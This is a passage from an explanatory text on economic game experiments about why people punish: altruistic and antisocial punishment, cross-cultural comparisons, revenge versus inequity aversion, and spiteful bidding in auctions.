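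Giving the same people a second punishment task can also reveal hidden groups. In the Japanese experiment reported in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, people who rejected at least one unfair ultimatum offer had an average prosociality score of 0.04, and those who rejected none averaged −0.03, on a scale with an overall mean of zero. The difference was not statistically significant. But 144 of the 263 rejecters also paid to punish unfairness as third-party observers, and they averaged 0.35, which implies an average of about −0.33 for the other 119. The researchers call the 144 altruistic punishers and the 119 spiteful punishers.

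These averages don't yet establish two kinds of rejecter. If prosocial people are more likely to punish on a stranger's behalf, sorting any group by third-party punishment will separate more generous people from less generous ones, even if rejecting offers is independent of generosity. The evidence for two kinds would be stronger if the difference in generosity were larger among people who rejected offers than among people who accepted them. "Spiteful" is also too strong a word for someone who will pay to retaliate for herself but not for a stranger.

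The difference between 0.35 and −0.33 suggests that third-party punishment goes with generosity more closely than rejection does. This gives some support to strong reciprocity, although the Norwegian participants, who also punished people who hadn't harmed them, showed almost no link between punishment and generosity.

Conditional cooperators and free riders in Nottingham could also have punished at equal rates for different reasons, with conditional cooperators enforcing a norm and free riders trying to catch up. Weber and colleagues tested this by varying the price of punishment. Free riders who only wanted to catch up should stop punishing when each token spent removes just one, because the gap in earnings then stays the same. At that price, free riders cut their average spending from 1.19 tokens to 0.68, and conditional cooperators from 1.19 to 0.56. Both groups therefore seem to care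 partly about the gap and partly about something else, such as retaliation.

One result weakly suggests that free riders and conditional cooperators punish for different motives. In the first Nottingham experiment, free riders who felt more envy and jealousy spent significantly more on punishment, but the relationship was not significant among conditional cooperators. For jealousy, the correlations were 0.34 among free riders and 0.10 among conditional cooperators. With only 22 free riders and 49 conditional cooperators, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The free riders also chose their targets much as a norm enforcer would, and none punished anyone who had contributed at least as much as they had.

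## Punishment of cooperators, and what comparisons between societies show

Students in some cities often punish people who have contributed as much as they have or more, unlike the free riders in the first Nottingham experiment. This antisocial punishment is hard to reconcile with the idea that people punish out of concern for the group, because it falls on people who make everyone else richer. But comparisons between societies also provide the best evidence against treating generosity and punishment as separate. In one large study, the societies that punished more also gave more.

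### Sixteen cities

Herrmann and colleagues ran the public goods game described earlier with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each group played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and players never learned who had punished them.

Punishment of free riders differed only slightly between the cities, but antisocial punishment differed greatly. It was rare in Boston, while students in some cities punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, as harshly as they punished free riders. This table lists eight of the cities, from least to most antisocial punishment.

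| City | Average contribution without punishment (of 20 tokens) | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Across all 16 cities, those with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions in the rounds with punishment (rank correlation −0.90). The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Each token spent on punishment destroys four in total, and average earnings differed by more than 250 percentage points between the highest- and lowest-earning cities.

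When nobody could punish, however, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston. In the researchers' ranking of the cities, antisocial punishment had almost no correlation with contributions in the rounds without punishment. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) describe a similar result in *Homo homini lupus?*. American and Romanian students cooperated about equally when they could not punish, but the Romanians often punished cooperators when they could. It is therefore hard to predict whom a group of students will punish from how much they give.

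Antisocial punishment may reduce contributions partly because people expect it. In the first round with punishment, before anyone had been punished, students contributed less in cities where cooperators were later punished more (rank correlation −0.78). Low contributors in those cities also responded less to punishment, perhaps because contributing more would not have protected them.

Herrmann and colleagues compared cities and found that students punished cooperators more in countries that scored low on either of two measures. One was how strongly people condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging in the World Values Survey. The other was an index of the rule of law, which covers confidence in the police, the courts and contracts.

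It is hard to tell from only 15 countries which national characteristic matters. Sylwester and colleagues note that antisocial punishment is also more common in countries that are poorer, less democratic and less individualistic, and these characteristics tend to go together. Herbert Gintis connected low antisocial punishment with democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* pointed to China as an exception, because it has little democracy and little antisocial punishment.

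### Why people punish cooperators

Some antisocial punishers are probably taking revenge. Someone who is punished after contributing little can guess that a high contributor punished them, and retaliate in the next round. In 15 of the 16 cities, students who had just received more punishment then spent more on antisocial punishment, although the effect was highly significant in only seven. Revenge can't explain every case, because some students punished cooperators in the first round.

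Revenge may explain much of the difference between countries. In *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies*, Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023) analysed single-round games played by 360 students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey, so nobody had an earlier punishment to avenge. They expected more antisocial punishment in Morocco and Turkey, but found slightly less. Punishment was also weaker in their version, as each token spent on it removed two tokens from the target instead of three. However, Sylwester and colleagues cite single-round experiments in which Russian participants punished cooperators more than Swiss participants did, so some national differences appear even without revenge.

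People may also dislike anyone who makes them look bad by raising the standard. Pleasant and Barclay (2018), in *Why hate the good guy?*, had some participants compete to be chosen as partners for a later trust game, which gave them a reason to stop others from looking generous. These participants engaged in more antisocial punishment, and neither confusion nor differences in contributions explained the increase. In another experiment, Americans voted to expel unusually generous group members as well as selfish ones.

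The 16-city data fit this explanation less well. In most cities, students spent less on antisocial punishment the more the target had contributed, whereas if they resented generosity, they should have punished the most generous hardest. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some punishers wanted their targets to contribute even more. In *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, Bryson, Mitchell and Powers note that the lowest contributor sometimes punished the second lowest, apparently to get them to contribute more, while continuing to free ride.

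Sylwester and colleagues favour competition for rank as the explanation for antisocial punishment. At the usual price, a punisher gains as much ground on a generous target as on a stingy one, but a player who only wants rank should stop punishing when each token spent removes just one from the target. Antisocial punishment did disappear at that price in a Swiss experiment. In an experiment with Dutch speakers, however, it still made up about a fifth of all punishment at that price, and 13% even when punishers had to pay three tokens to remove one, so competition for rank can explain only part of it.

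Several findings count against confusion as an explanation, which would undermine the others if it were true. Confused players would punish without regard to contributions. Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *‘Altruistic’ and ‘antisocial’ punishers are one and the same*, reanalysed the 16-city data and found that students used 46% of their chances to punish someone below the group's median contribution, 18% of their chances to punish someone above it, and 8% at the median. This pattern looks deliberate, although the low figure at the median may partly come from harmonious groups in which everyone contributed the same amount. Students also had to pass a test of the rules before playing, and the Russian and Swiss participants accurately predicted how much antisocial punishment there would be.

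### The same people punish in both directions

Researchers often call the punishment of free riders "altruistic punishment" because it can benefit the rest of the group. If altruism is also the motive, people who punish free riders should be more generous than the other members of their group, and they should not punish cooperators. Eriksson and colleagues tested both predictions by comparing the four members of each group with one another, so differences between cities could not affect the result.

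Neither prediction held. Students who contributed more in the rounds without punishment were no more likely to punish low contributors. The average correlation was −0.01 across 247 groups, with a 95% range from about −0.08 to 0.06. Students who punished low contributors more often also tended to punish high contributors more often. That correlation averaged 0.29 and was positive in every city, from 0.06 in Athens to 0.65 in Riyadh.

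The researchers then ran a new experiment with 160 participants in Sweden. In some rounds, each player had a "vicarious donor", another group member who chose her contribution. Every contributed token returned only half a token to each player, so a donor who gave away all 20 of someone's tokens helped the group but left that person 10 tokens worse off. Players now mostly punished donors for contributing too much.

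Some participants had punished low contributors in the ordinary game but never a high contributor, so they looked like altruistic punishers. Yet 60% of them punished a donor for a high contribution on their behalf, and only 37% punished a donor for a low one. They seem to have been retaliating against whoever cost them money, and in the ordinary game those were the free riders.

A correlation of 0.29 leaves room for many people who punish only free riders, so "one and the same" is still too strong. Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2019), in *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment*, used a statistical model to sort the students from the 16 cities into types. They estimated that about 65% punished only free riders and 35% punished both free riders and cooperators. In the 2020 version, they set aside the 17.7% who never punished anyone and put the share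 who punished both at 30.3%. People who punish cooperators therefore usually punish free riders too, but they are a minority of those who punish.

"Altruistic punishment" is therefore accurate only as a description of the punishment's effects. Groups that punished low contributors more also contributed more, but whether someone punishes free riders is almost no guide to how generous she is.

### Societies that punish more and give more

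Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, ran games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, Fijian islanders and residents of Missouri. The stake was a local day's wage. Third-party observers could give up a fifth of their money to punish a dictator, the player who decided how to divide the stake. The share who would punish a dictator for giving nothing ranged from about 28% among the Hadza and the Tsimane of Bolivia to over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya.

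The researchers compared each society's average gift in a dictator game without punishment with the lowest gift that observers in a separate game would, on average, leave unpunished. In societies where this minimum was 10 percentage points higher, dictators gave about two to three points more. The link held when the researchers controlled for continent.

This result concerns the averages of societies, and averages can rise together even if no individual's generosity is related to her punishing. Suppose three villages have 100 people each, and in each village a villager's giving tells us nothing about whether she punishes:

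| Village | Give and punish | Only give | Only punish | Neither | Share who give | Share who punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 80% |

In village A, 20% of givers punish, and so do 20% of non-givers. In village C, both figures are 80%. The correlation between giving and punishing is zero within every village, but it is +1 across the three village averages. Pooling all 300 people gives a correlation of 0.24, which comes entirely from the differences between villages.

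Real societies could easily follow this pattern. If punishment is common, everyone has reason to learn a norm of giving, including people who never punish. Henrich and colleagues offer a similar explanation, arguing that norms of fairness and the willingness to enforce them evolved together in each society. Their finding is therefore compatible with the zero correlation that Eriksson and colleagues found within groups, although the two studies also used different games.

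Across societies, the link between punishment and generosity also depends on whom people punish. Henrich and colleagues related giving to the punishment of stingy dictators, whereas in the 16 cities antisocial punishment went with lower contributions when people could punish and with no difference when they couldn't. In six of Henrich and colleagues' populations, some people rejected ultimatum offers of more than half, losing more money than the proposer did. Sylwester and colleagues mention the suggestion that people in gift-giving cultures refuse such offers because they don't want to be in someone's debt.

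Comparisons between societies can also obscure differences within them. In Henrich and colleagues' data, differences between populations accounted for only 38% of the variation in third-party punishment and 34% of the variation in ultimatum rejections. The rest was between people in the same population, or was noise. Both shares are smaller than Otto (2026) would suggest, which says that cultural background explains most of the variation in cross-national cooperation experiments.

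### Evolutionary models with antisocial punishers

Many evolutionary models leave out free riders who punish. Hauser, Nowak and Rand, in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, tested how much this omission matters. Players in their model either contribute or free ride, and they copy strategies that earn more but sometimes switch to a random one. If the only punishers are cooperators who punish free riders, punishment that hurts free riders enough can help cooperation spread.

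The researchers then allowed all eight combinations of contributing or not, punishing contributors or not, and punishing free riders or not. When individuals often switch strategies at random, every strategy stays fairly common, so contributors receive as much punishment as free riders. The two effects cancel out, so punishment does not increase cooperation.

Other models differ on which punishers survive. Sylwester and colleagues describe one in which players who punished both cooperators and free riders displaced everyone else, which resembles what Eriksson and colleagues found in people. In the models that Bryson and colleagues report, antisocial punishment spread only if punishing brought some extra benefit, which they think is social status. In a further set of models, evolution favoured punishing free riders and eliminated other punishment when players could build reputations. If that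 is right, anonymous experiments may overstate how often people punish cooperators in everyday life, where others can usually see who did it.

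## Experiments that separate the motives for punishment

Suppose a man cheats a woman in a game, and she pays 3 tokens to take 9 from him. She may want to stop him from cheating again (deterrence) or make him suffer for what he did (retribution). She may also want to reduce his lead, get ahead of him, or show him that she is angry. Retribution by the victim is retaliation, which some researchers call revenge. The motive matters because a generous person could easily want to deter a cheat, but has less reason to want to be ahead of everyone else.

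Experimenters separate these motives by removing one purpose that punishment could serve and seeing whether people still punish. For each motive, the table shows whether someone with only that motive would punish in each situation.

| Motive | They never meet again | He never finds out | Each token removes only one | A lottery put her behind him | He cheated her but is not ahead | She can also send him a message |
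|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Only to protect others | No | Yes | No | Yes | Perhaps less |
| Retribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reducing inequality | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gaining rank | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expressing anger | Yes | Less | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Less |

In a repeated game where the target sees the punishment and loses more than the punisher pays, all five motives can lead to the same choice. A person who is spiteful in the strict sense would punish in every column, even if nobody had cheated her.

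### Punishment that the target never discovers

Researchers have often interpreted punishment in one-shot games as retribution, because the punisher cannot gain from the target's later behaviour. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* questions this interpretation, because a punisher may hope that the target will treat other people better after the experiment.

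*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) ruled this out by hiding the punishment. In each game, a punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a trustee, who received between two and six times as much. The trustee returned 0%, 25% or 50% to one of them, and a computer chose how much the other got back. The punisher then received another 5 francs, and each franc he spent on punishment took two from the trustee. The 111 punishers, all men, each played 54 games with different partners.

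In some games the trustee would learn whether the punisher had punished him. In the rest he wasn't told, and he couldn't work it out from his final payment because he didn't know how much the experimenters had multiplied the money or what the computer had returned.

Punishers spent more to punish trustees who had returned nothing than those who had returned half, even when the trustee would never know about the punishment. Victims did this, and so did observers, though less strongly. Punishers also spent more on hidden punishment when the trustee had chosen to return nothing than when the computer had made that choice. A dislike of the payoff gap therefore can't fully explain hidden punishment, and retribution is the best remaining explanation for the rest.

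Punishers spent even more when the trustee would find out about the punishment. This is consistent with deterrence, but Crockett and colleagues note that finding out might also hurt the trustee, which would satisfy a wish for retribution. A helping game described by Raihani and Bshary provides clearer evidence of deterrence. People tended to punish more when future partners would hear about it, and those partners were more likely to help someone with a reputation for punishing.

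Asking people why they punish may not reveal retribution. In Crockett and colleagues' study, participants rated deterrence 3.06 out of 5 on average as a motive, and retribution 1.75. Deterrence ratings correlated at 0.42 with how much more a person spent on open than on hidden punishment, but retribution ratings had almost no correlation (0.02) with the behavioural measure of retribution. However, the reported statistics imply that these correlations cover only about 45 people, too few to rule out a modest link between retribution ratings and behaviour.

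### Harm that cannot close the gap

In Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (2005), some punishers could not change the gap between their own payoff and their target's. Participants played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in groups of three, in which cooperating cost a player 8 tokens and gave 12 to each of the other two. Each player then decided how much to punish the others if they had cooperated and if they had defected. In one version, each token spent on punishment removed 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3⅓ from a cooperator. In the other, it removed only one, so the gap stayed the same.

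| Who punished whom | Cheap punishment | One-for-one punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators punishing defectors | 68.5% of 73 | 59.6% of 47 |
| Cooperators punishing cooperators | 6.8% of 73 | 0% of 47 |
| Defectors punishing defectors | 40.4% of 47 | 2.2% of 46 |
| Defectors punishing cooperators | 34.0% of 47 | 0% of 46 |

Most cooperators still punished defectors when doing so could not narrow the gap in payoffs. Those who punished took an average of 8.3 tokens from defectors in the cheap version and 8.0 in the expensive one, so they spent about two and a half times as much to do almost the same harm. Falk and colleagues conclude that retaliation is the most important motive for this punishment.

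When destroying one token cost one token, defectors almost completely stopped punishing. Before punishment, a defector in this game never earns less than anyone else, so defectors who punished when punishment destroyed more than it cost were breaking a tie or extending a lead, not trying to catch up. Falk and colleagues call this punishment spiteful, but concern for relative payoff describes the motive better, because a spiteful person could still have paid one token to destroy one.

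These results don't show that cooperators are more vengeful by nature, because defectors have little to avenge when nobody has treated them worse than they treated others. When free riders in Nottingham did meet someone who had contributed even less than they had, 39% punished at the one-for-one price.

Bone and Raihani (2015), in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge*, point out that punishers in groups may also be trying to reduce inequality across the whole group, not just their own gap with the defector, and that a two-player game removes this possibility. Suppose two cooperators have 24 tokens each and a defector has 44. If one cooperator spends 8 tokens to remove 8 from the defector, she has 16, the other cooperator has 24 and the defector has 36. Her own gap with the defector is still 20, but the other cooperator's has fallen from 20 to 12.

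### Theft that does not leave the victim behind

A cheat usually takes something from his victim and ends up richer than her, so she may punish him out of revenge or because of the inequality. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, separated these motives in a game with 560 online workers. One player started with 70 cents and her partner with 10, 30 or 70. He could steal 20 cents from her, which left her with 50 and him with 30, 50 or 90. She could then pay 10 cents to remove 30 from him.

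In Raihani and McAuliffe's experiment, the victim lost the same amount in every condition, but theft made punishment more likely only when it left her with less than the thief. They concluded that people punish because they dislike having less than a cheat, and found no evidence that revenge was a motive.

Bone and Raihani reached a different conclusion with a similar game and 4,912 American workers, half of them potential victims. They varied the starting amounts and let each victim spend up to 20 cents on punishment. Each cent spent took three cents from the punished player in some games and one cent in others. The table shows how many victims punished.

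| What the partner did | One cent removes three | One cent removes one |
|---|---|---|
| Did not steal | 4% | 3% |
| Stole, but the victim was not behind | 19% | 6% |
| Stole and left the victim behind | 34% | 10% |

When punishment was cheaper, theft alone raised the punishment rate by 15 percentage points, and theft that left the victim with less than the thief raised it by another 15. When punishers paid as much as they took away, victims were still more likely to punish thieves than non-thieves, although punishment could not reduce inequality. The further increase when theft left the victim with less than the thief was no longer statistically significant.

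The amount punishers spent also suggests both motives. When cheap punishment could restore equality, they most often chose exactly the amount needed, even in the versions where it cost more. When they still had at least as much as the thief after the theft, they most often chose the harshest punishment available. This looks like revenge, although a wish to be further ahead would have the same effect.

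Bone and Raihani suggest that the earlier study may have failed to detect revenge because it included Indian as well as American workers, or because a drop from $0.70 to $0.50 feels smaller than one from $1.10 to $0.90. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because the earlier study had only about 47 victims in each condition, and a test that small would miss a 15-point increase roughly half the time.

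Later work favours revenge as the main motive for punishment. Deutchman and colleagues (2021) titled their paper *Punishment is strongly motivated by revenge and weakly motivated by inequity aversion*. Medical Xpress (2020) describes an online game that paired thousands of strangers to test whether revenge, inequity or both lead people to punish. In *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, Marczyk (2017) found that people did not reliably punish someone who created inequality without costing anyone else money. He argues that people respond mainly to the harm someone has done, and that inequality has a secondary effect.

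It remains unclear how strong the motive of revenge is at the one-for-one price. Only 10% of Bone and Raihani's victims punished a thief who ended up with more money than they had, compared with about 60% of the cooperators in Zurich. The Zurich students may have felt more strongly about defection in a group, or may have wanted to narrow the gap between the defector and the other cooperator. A vengeful person may also punish less when the same harm costs three times as much, so the fall from 34% to 10% can't be attributed entirely to a concern for equality.

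### Unequal incomes with no wrongdoer

The clearest test of a concern for equality is an unequal outcome that nobody caused. In a 2007 experiment by Christopher Dawes and colleagues, which Bone and Raihani describe, groups of four received random incomes. Each player could then pay to reduce or increase the others' incomes. Players reduced the incomes of the richest members the most and increased those of the poorest the most.

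Neither retribution nor deterrence explains why people took from the rich and gave to the poor, because nobody had done anything wrong. A concern for equality explains both choices. A concern for rank could explain only the taking, because giving costs money and brings a rival closer.

Raihani and McAuliffe cite a follow-up in which people who reduced high incomes more also tended to punish free riders more. Some punishment of free riders may therefore come from a dislike of high earners, however they got their money. We can't tell how much from the random-income experiment, because its players had no way to free ride. Players also didn't know what the other three would do, so they couldn't choose the amount that would make everyone's income equal.

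### Messages and private refusals

If people punish to express anger, they should punish less when they can express it in words. Xiao and Houser tested this in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior* (2005) with 148 pairs of students playing a $20 ultimatum game. In 86 pairs, the responder could send the proposer a written message with her decision.

Among responders offered $4 or less, 12 of the 20 who could not send a message rejected the offer, compared with 6 of the 19 who could. Most of those 19 wrote something angry or critical, including some who took the money. One who accepted $4 wrote, "You are lucky I'm broke!" The difference in rejection rates is large, at about 28 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% range runs from about −2 to 58. It was statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the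 predicted direction.

*Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2023) reports larger experiments, in which 203 people in a laboratory and then 1,681 online played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against preprogrammed partners. Cooperators punished defectors slightly less often when they could first tell them how they felt, which suggests that the effect is real. In the online experiment, choosing an emoji that the partner would never see did not significantly change this punishment, and it made participants less cooperative.

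This conflicts with a public goods experiment by Dickinson and Masclet, which Philippsen and colleagues describe, in which people punished less after writing messages they knew nobody would send. It is therefore unclear whether expressing anger reduces punishment only when the message reaches someone. In Philippsen and colleagues' experiments, though, most punishment remained even when people could communicate their anger.

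Some people turn down money even when this hurts nobody else. In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer loses her share while the proposer keeps his. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found that 30–40% of responders rejected unfair offers in this game, compared with 60–70% in the ultimatum game. A similar share rejected them in the impunity game when the proposer would never learn of it. They argue that anger commits people to acting consistently, whatever the immediate consequences.

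These responders may still have cared what the experimenters thought. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, repeated both versions with 427 Chinese students. Some decided in front of an experimenter, while others decided alone and put their answer in a ballot box, so that nobody could tell whose it was. The table shows how many rejected an offer of 2 yuan out of 10.

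| | Proposer would learn of the decision | Proposer would not learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| An experimenter was watching | 59% | 58% |
| Nobody was watching | 53% | 31% |

An audience of either kind increased rejection by more than 20 percentage points, but nearly a third of students refused the money in complete privacy. Those students can't have been deterring the proposer, getting even with him, reducing inequality or telling him they were angry.

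A rejection in the impunity game is neither costly punishment nor retaliation, because only the person who rejects the offer loses money. Some rejections in the ultimatum game probably come from the same refusal to accept an insulting offer. Researchers who treat every rejection as punishment, or use rejections to estimate an envy parameter, may therefore overstate how many people want to harm the proposer. Paying to remove a thief's money is better evidence of retaliation than rejecting an offer.

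### Models of intentions and models of outcomes

In outcome-based models such as Fehr and Schmidt's, a player cares only about how much each person ends up with. In intention-based models, she also cares about how others chose to treat her. Matthew Rabin's 1993 model judges another player's kindness by comparing what he chose to give her with what he could have given, in light of what he expected her to do. A simplified version of the idea is:

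Uᵢ = xᵢ + ρᵢ × kⱼ × xⱼ

As before, xᵢ is her payoff and xⱼ is the other player's. The term kⱼ is his kindness towards her, which is positive if he treated her well, negative if he treated her badly and zero if he had no choice. The number ρᵢ measures how strongly she reciprocates.

Suppose her ρ is 2 and a thief's kindness is −0.6. Each token he loses is worth 1.2 tokens to her, so she will pay one token to take one away from him. If a lottery had taken her money instead, his kindness would be zero and she would pay nothing.

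Fehr and Schmidt's model makes different predictions in both cases. It predicts the same punishment whether a thief or a lottery produced the payoffs. It also implies that even an extremely envious player would not punish one richer player at the one-for-one price, because the threshold given earlier, (1 + α)/α, is always above one.

Falk and Fischbacher's model of reciprocity combines the two approaches. A player judges kindness by comparing payoffs, but reacts less strongly to an unequal outcome that the other player did not intend.

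Three of the results above need something like intentions:

- Crockett and colleagues' punishers spent more when a person had chosen to return nothing than when a computer had.
- Cooperators in Zurich punished defectors at the one-for-one price.
- Bone and Raihani's victims punished thieves who had no more money than they did.

People reduced high incomes that came from a random draw, and victims chose the exact punishment that restored equality. Explaining these results requires a concern for outcomes as well as intentions. Private rejections in the impunity game fit neither outcome-based nor intention-based models, because they cost the responder money, leave her further behind and have no effect on the proposer.

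Like the single-number models mentioned earlier, the simplified formula uses the same ρ for kindness and for harm. None of these experiments supports that assumption, and separate values would explain the punishment equally well.

### Which motives are common, and which fit with generosity

*Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) examined how common each motive is by giving 2,010 British and American adults six versions of the stealing game. The versions varied whether the thief ended up richer, whether a computer made the choice, whether punishment cost as much as it destroyed, and whether the victim was someone else. In each version, participants decided whether to punish a partner who stole and one who didn't. Each motive should produce a different pattern across the 12 decisions.

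| Pattern of punishment | People who followed it exactly |
|---|---|
| Never punished | 873 |
| Punished only thieves who ended up richer than their victims | 265 |
| Punished theft more broadly (deterrence, norm enforcement or revenge) | 50 |
| Punished to get ahead or increase a lead | 6 |
| Punished only people who did not steal | 0 |
| Fitted no pattern exactly | 816 |

Claessens and colleagues conclude that motives related to inequality are more common than attempts to change behaviour. This need not contradict the evidence for revenge, because participants in their games were behind only if someone had stolen from them. The games therefore could not distinguish people who take revenge only when a thief comes out ahead from people who dislike being behind for any reason.

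The method also makes some motives easier to detect than others. A participant could match the pattern for avoiding disadvantage by punishing once, but the revenge pattern required five punishments and the competitive pattern ten. One mistaken choice could move a participant into the unclassified group. In addition, 38% of participants did not believe that their decisions affected real people's money.

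Taken together, the evidence suggests that victims punish mainly to retaliate, and that people retaliate more when the offender ends up ahead. People also care about equality when no one has committed an offence, but the experiments here don't show how often they care enough to pay to harm an innocent person. The desire to deter makes people punish more when the target or future partners will find out. Expressing anger to the target has a small effect in the largest experiments. Rank seems to matter mainly to a minority, including many of the defectors who punished in Zurich.

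Retaliation can coexist with prosocial cooperation. The Zurich cooperators had just given up 8 tokens to provide 24 to two strangers, and most were then willing to pay to harm a defector even when doing so would not narrow the gap between them. Punishing to deter harm to future victims is itself generous, since the punisher pays and other people benefit. A concern for equality can lead the same person to give to the poor and take from the rich. The wish to be ahead is the hardest to combine with generosity, because every gift to another player reduces the giver's lead.

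Claessens and colleagues' results also suggest why generosity poorly predicts how much someone punishes. In a separate task, they measured how much weight each person gave to a stranger's earnings when dividing money. People who gave the stranger more weight were more likely never to punish, but also more likely to follow the egalitarian pattern of punishing thieves who ended up richer than their victims, even when the victim was someone else. These two tendencies have opposite effects on the overall amount of punishment.

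Never punishing isn't always a sign of goodwill. Of the people who never punished, 72% said they would have taken money from someone if it had cost them nothing.

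## Harm for relative advantage in auctions, contests and money-burning games

People in the stealing games could retaliate because someone had wronged them. In an ordinary auction nobody has wronged anyone, but a bidder who cares how she does compared with her rivals still has a reason to harm them. Auctions and contests are useful for studying this motive because researchers can compare people's bids with the exact bid that theory gives for a purely self-interested player.

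### Why a losing bidder might raise the price

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A self-interested bidder should bid what the item is worth to her. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so bidding higher only adds cases in which she wins and pays more than the item is worth to her.

The highest losing bid sets the winner's price. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) works out how people would bid if a loser, who pays nothing, suffered a loss equal to *a* times the winner's profit. Suppose two bidders each know only their own value for the item, and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

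A bidder with value v considers raising her bid, b, by a tiny amount ε. If her rival still wins, he pays ε more, which is worth aε to her. When both follow the same bidding rule, he wins if his value is above v, which happens with probability 1 − v. Her expected gain is therefore a(1 − v)ε.

The risk is that she overtakes a rival who bid just above b. His value is also about v, so if b is above v, she takes on a loss of b − v that he would otherwise have suffered. This makes her worse off by (1 + a)(b − v). If bids rise by m for each unit of value, the probability of overtaking him is ε/m. She stops raising her bid when the gain equals the expected cost:

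a(1 − v) = (1 + a)(b − v)/m

The straight-line bidding rule that satisfies this at every value is:

b = ((1 + a)v + a) / (1 + 2a)

Morgan and colleagues reach the same formula by solving a differential equation, and show that it holds for any number of bidders. With a = 0.5, a bidder who values the item at 0.4 bids (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55. A bidder who values it at 0 bids 0.25, and one who values it at 1 bids 1. Bidders with low values bid furthest above their values because they are the most likely to lose and set the price.

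The seller benefits from this. In the two-bidder example, the bidder with the higher value still wins, but the average price rises from 0.33 to 0.50, and each bidder's expected profit halves.

Economists call this spiteful bidding, and some describe *a* as negative altruism, but a value of 0.5 doesn't require spite in the strict sense. Someone who cares as much about her lead over a rival as about her own payoff would behave the same way. She would give up one token only if her rival lost more than two. She would be willing to give up one token to destroy one of her rival's only if *a* were 1 or more.

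Spiteful bidding can also be strategic. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham point out in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* that in a closed market, a competitor's loss today may bring a firm profits later. Laboratory auctions with anonymous, changing rivals largely remove this reason for harming a rival.

### Spite, joy of winning, risk and mistakes

People in experiments often bid more than theory predicts, for several possible reasons. A bidder may enjoy winning for its own sake, which makes the item worth more to her. She may be risk-averse and bid high to make winning more certain, or she may misunderstand the auction. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

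| Explanation | Bids when the winner pays her own bid | Bids when the winner pays the second-highest bid | Effect of learning that a rival values the item more (second-price) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of a rival's profit | Too high | Above value, especially at low values | Bids move up towards the rival's value |
| Joy of winning | Too high | Above value by the same amount at all values | None |
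| Risk aversion | Too high | Equal to value | None |
| Mistakes | Too high or too low | Too high or too low, improving with practice | None |

High bids are poor evidence of spite in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid. Morgan and colleagues prove that for any level of spite *a*, some degree of risk aversion produces exactly the same bids. Bids in second-price auctions are more informative about spite.

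Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007), in *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions*, tested the prediction in the last column. Forty students played 30 rounds of second-price auctions in groups of four that changed every round. Each round had three auctions, and each student's value for the item stayed the same in all three. Students knew only their own value in the first auction, one rival's as well in the second, and everyone's in the third. They saw the results only after the third auction.

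When students learned that the one rival they knew about valued the item more than they did, the share who bid above their own value rose from 14% to 32%. Among students who learned that this rival valued it less, the share fell from 14% to 12%. Since these were the same people with the same values, a constant joy of winning cannot explain the change.

Students who knew that a rival valued the item more sometimes bid above their own value. Of these overbids, 90% were no higher than the rival's value, and 19% were exactly one token below it. One student overbid on about 70% of the occasions when the rival's value was known to be higher, nearly always bidding one token below that value. If the rival bids his own value, a bid one token below it takes away almost all of his profit with no risk of winning.

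Mistakes do not explain this pattern well. Bids below value became less common in the last ten rounds, as they should if students were learning, but bids above value did not decline consistently. In a questionnaire afterwards, 24 of the 40 students said they had overbid. Half of those said they had wanted to reduce the winner's earnings, although the question had not suggested any reasons.

These bids show that many people will harm a stranger who has done nothing to them when it costs little, but not that people will pay much to do it. The main risk was that the rival would bid less than his value, leaving the student with an item she had overpaid for. That risk was real but limited, because students with the highest value in their group bid exactly that value about two-thirds of the time when everyone's values were known.

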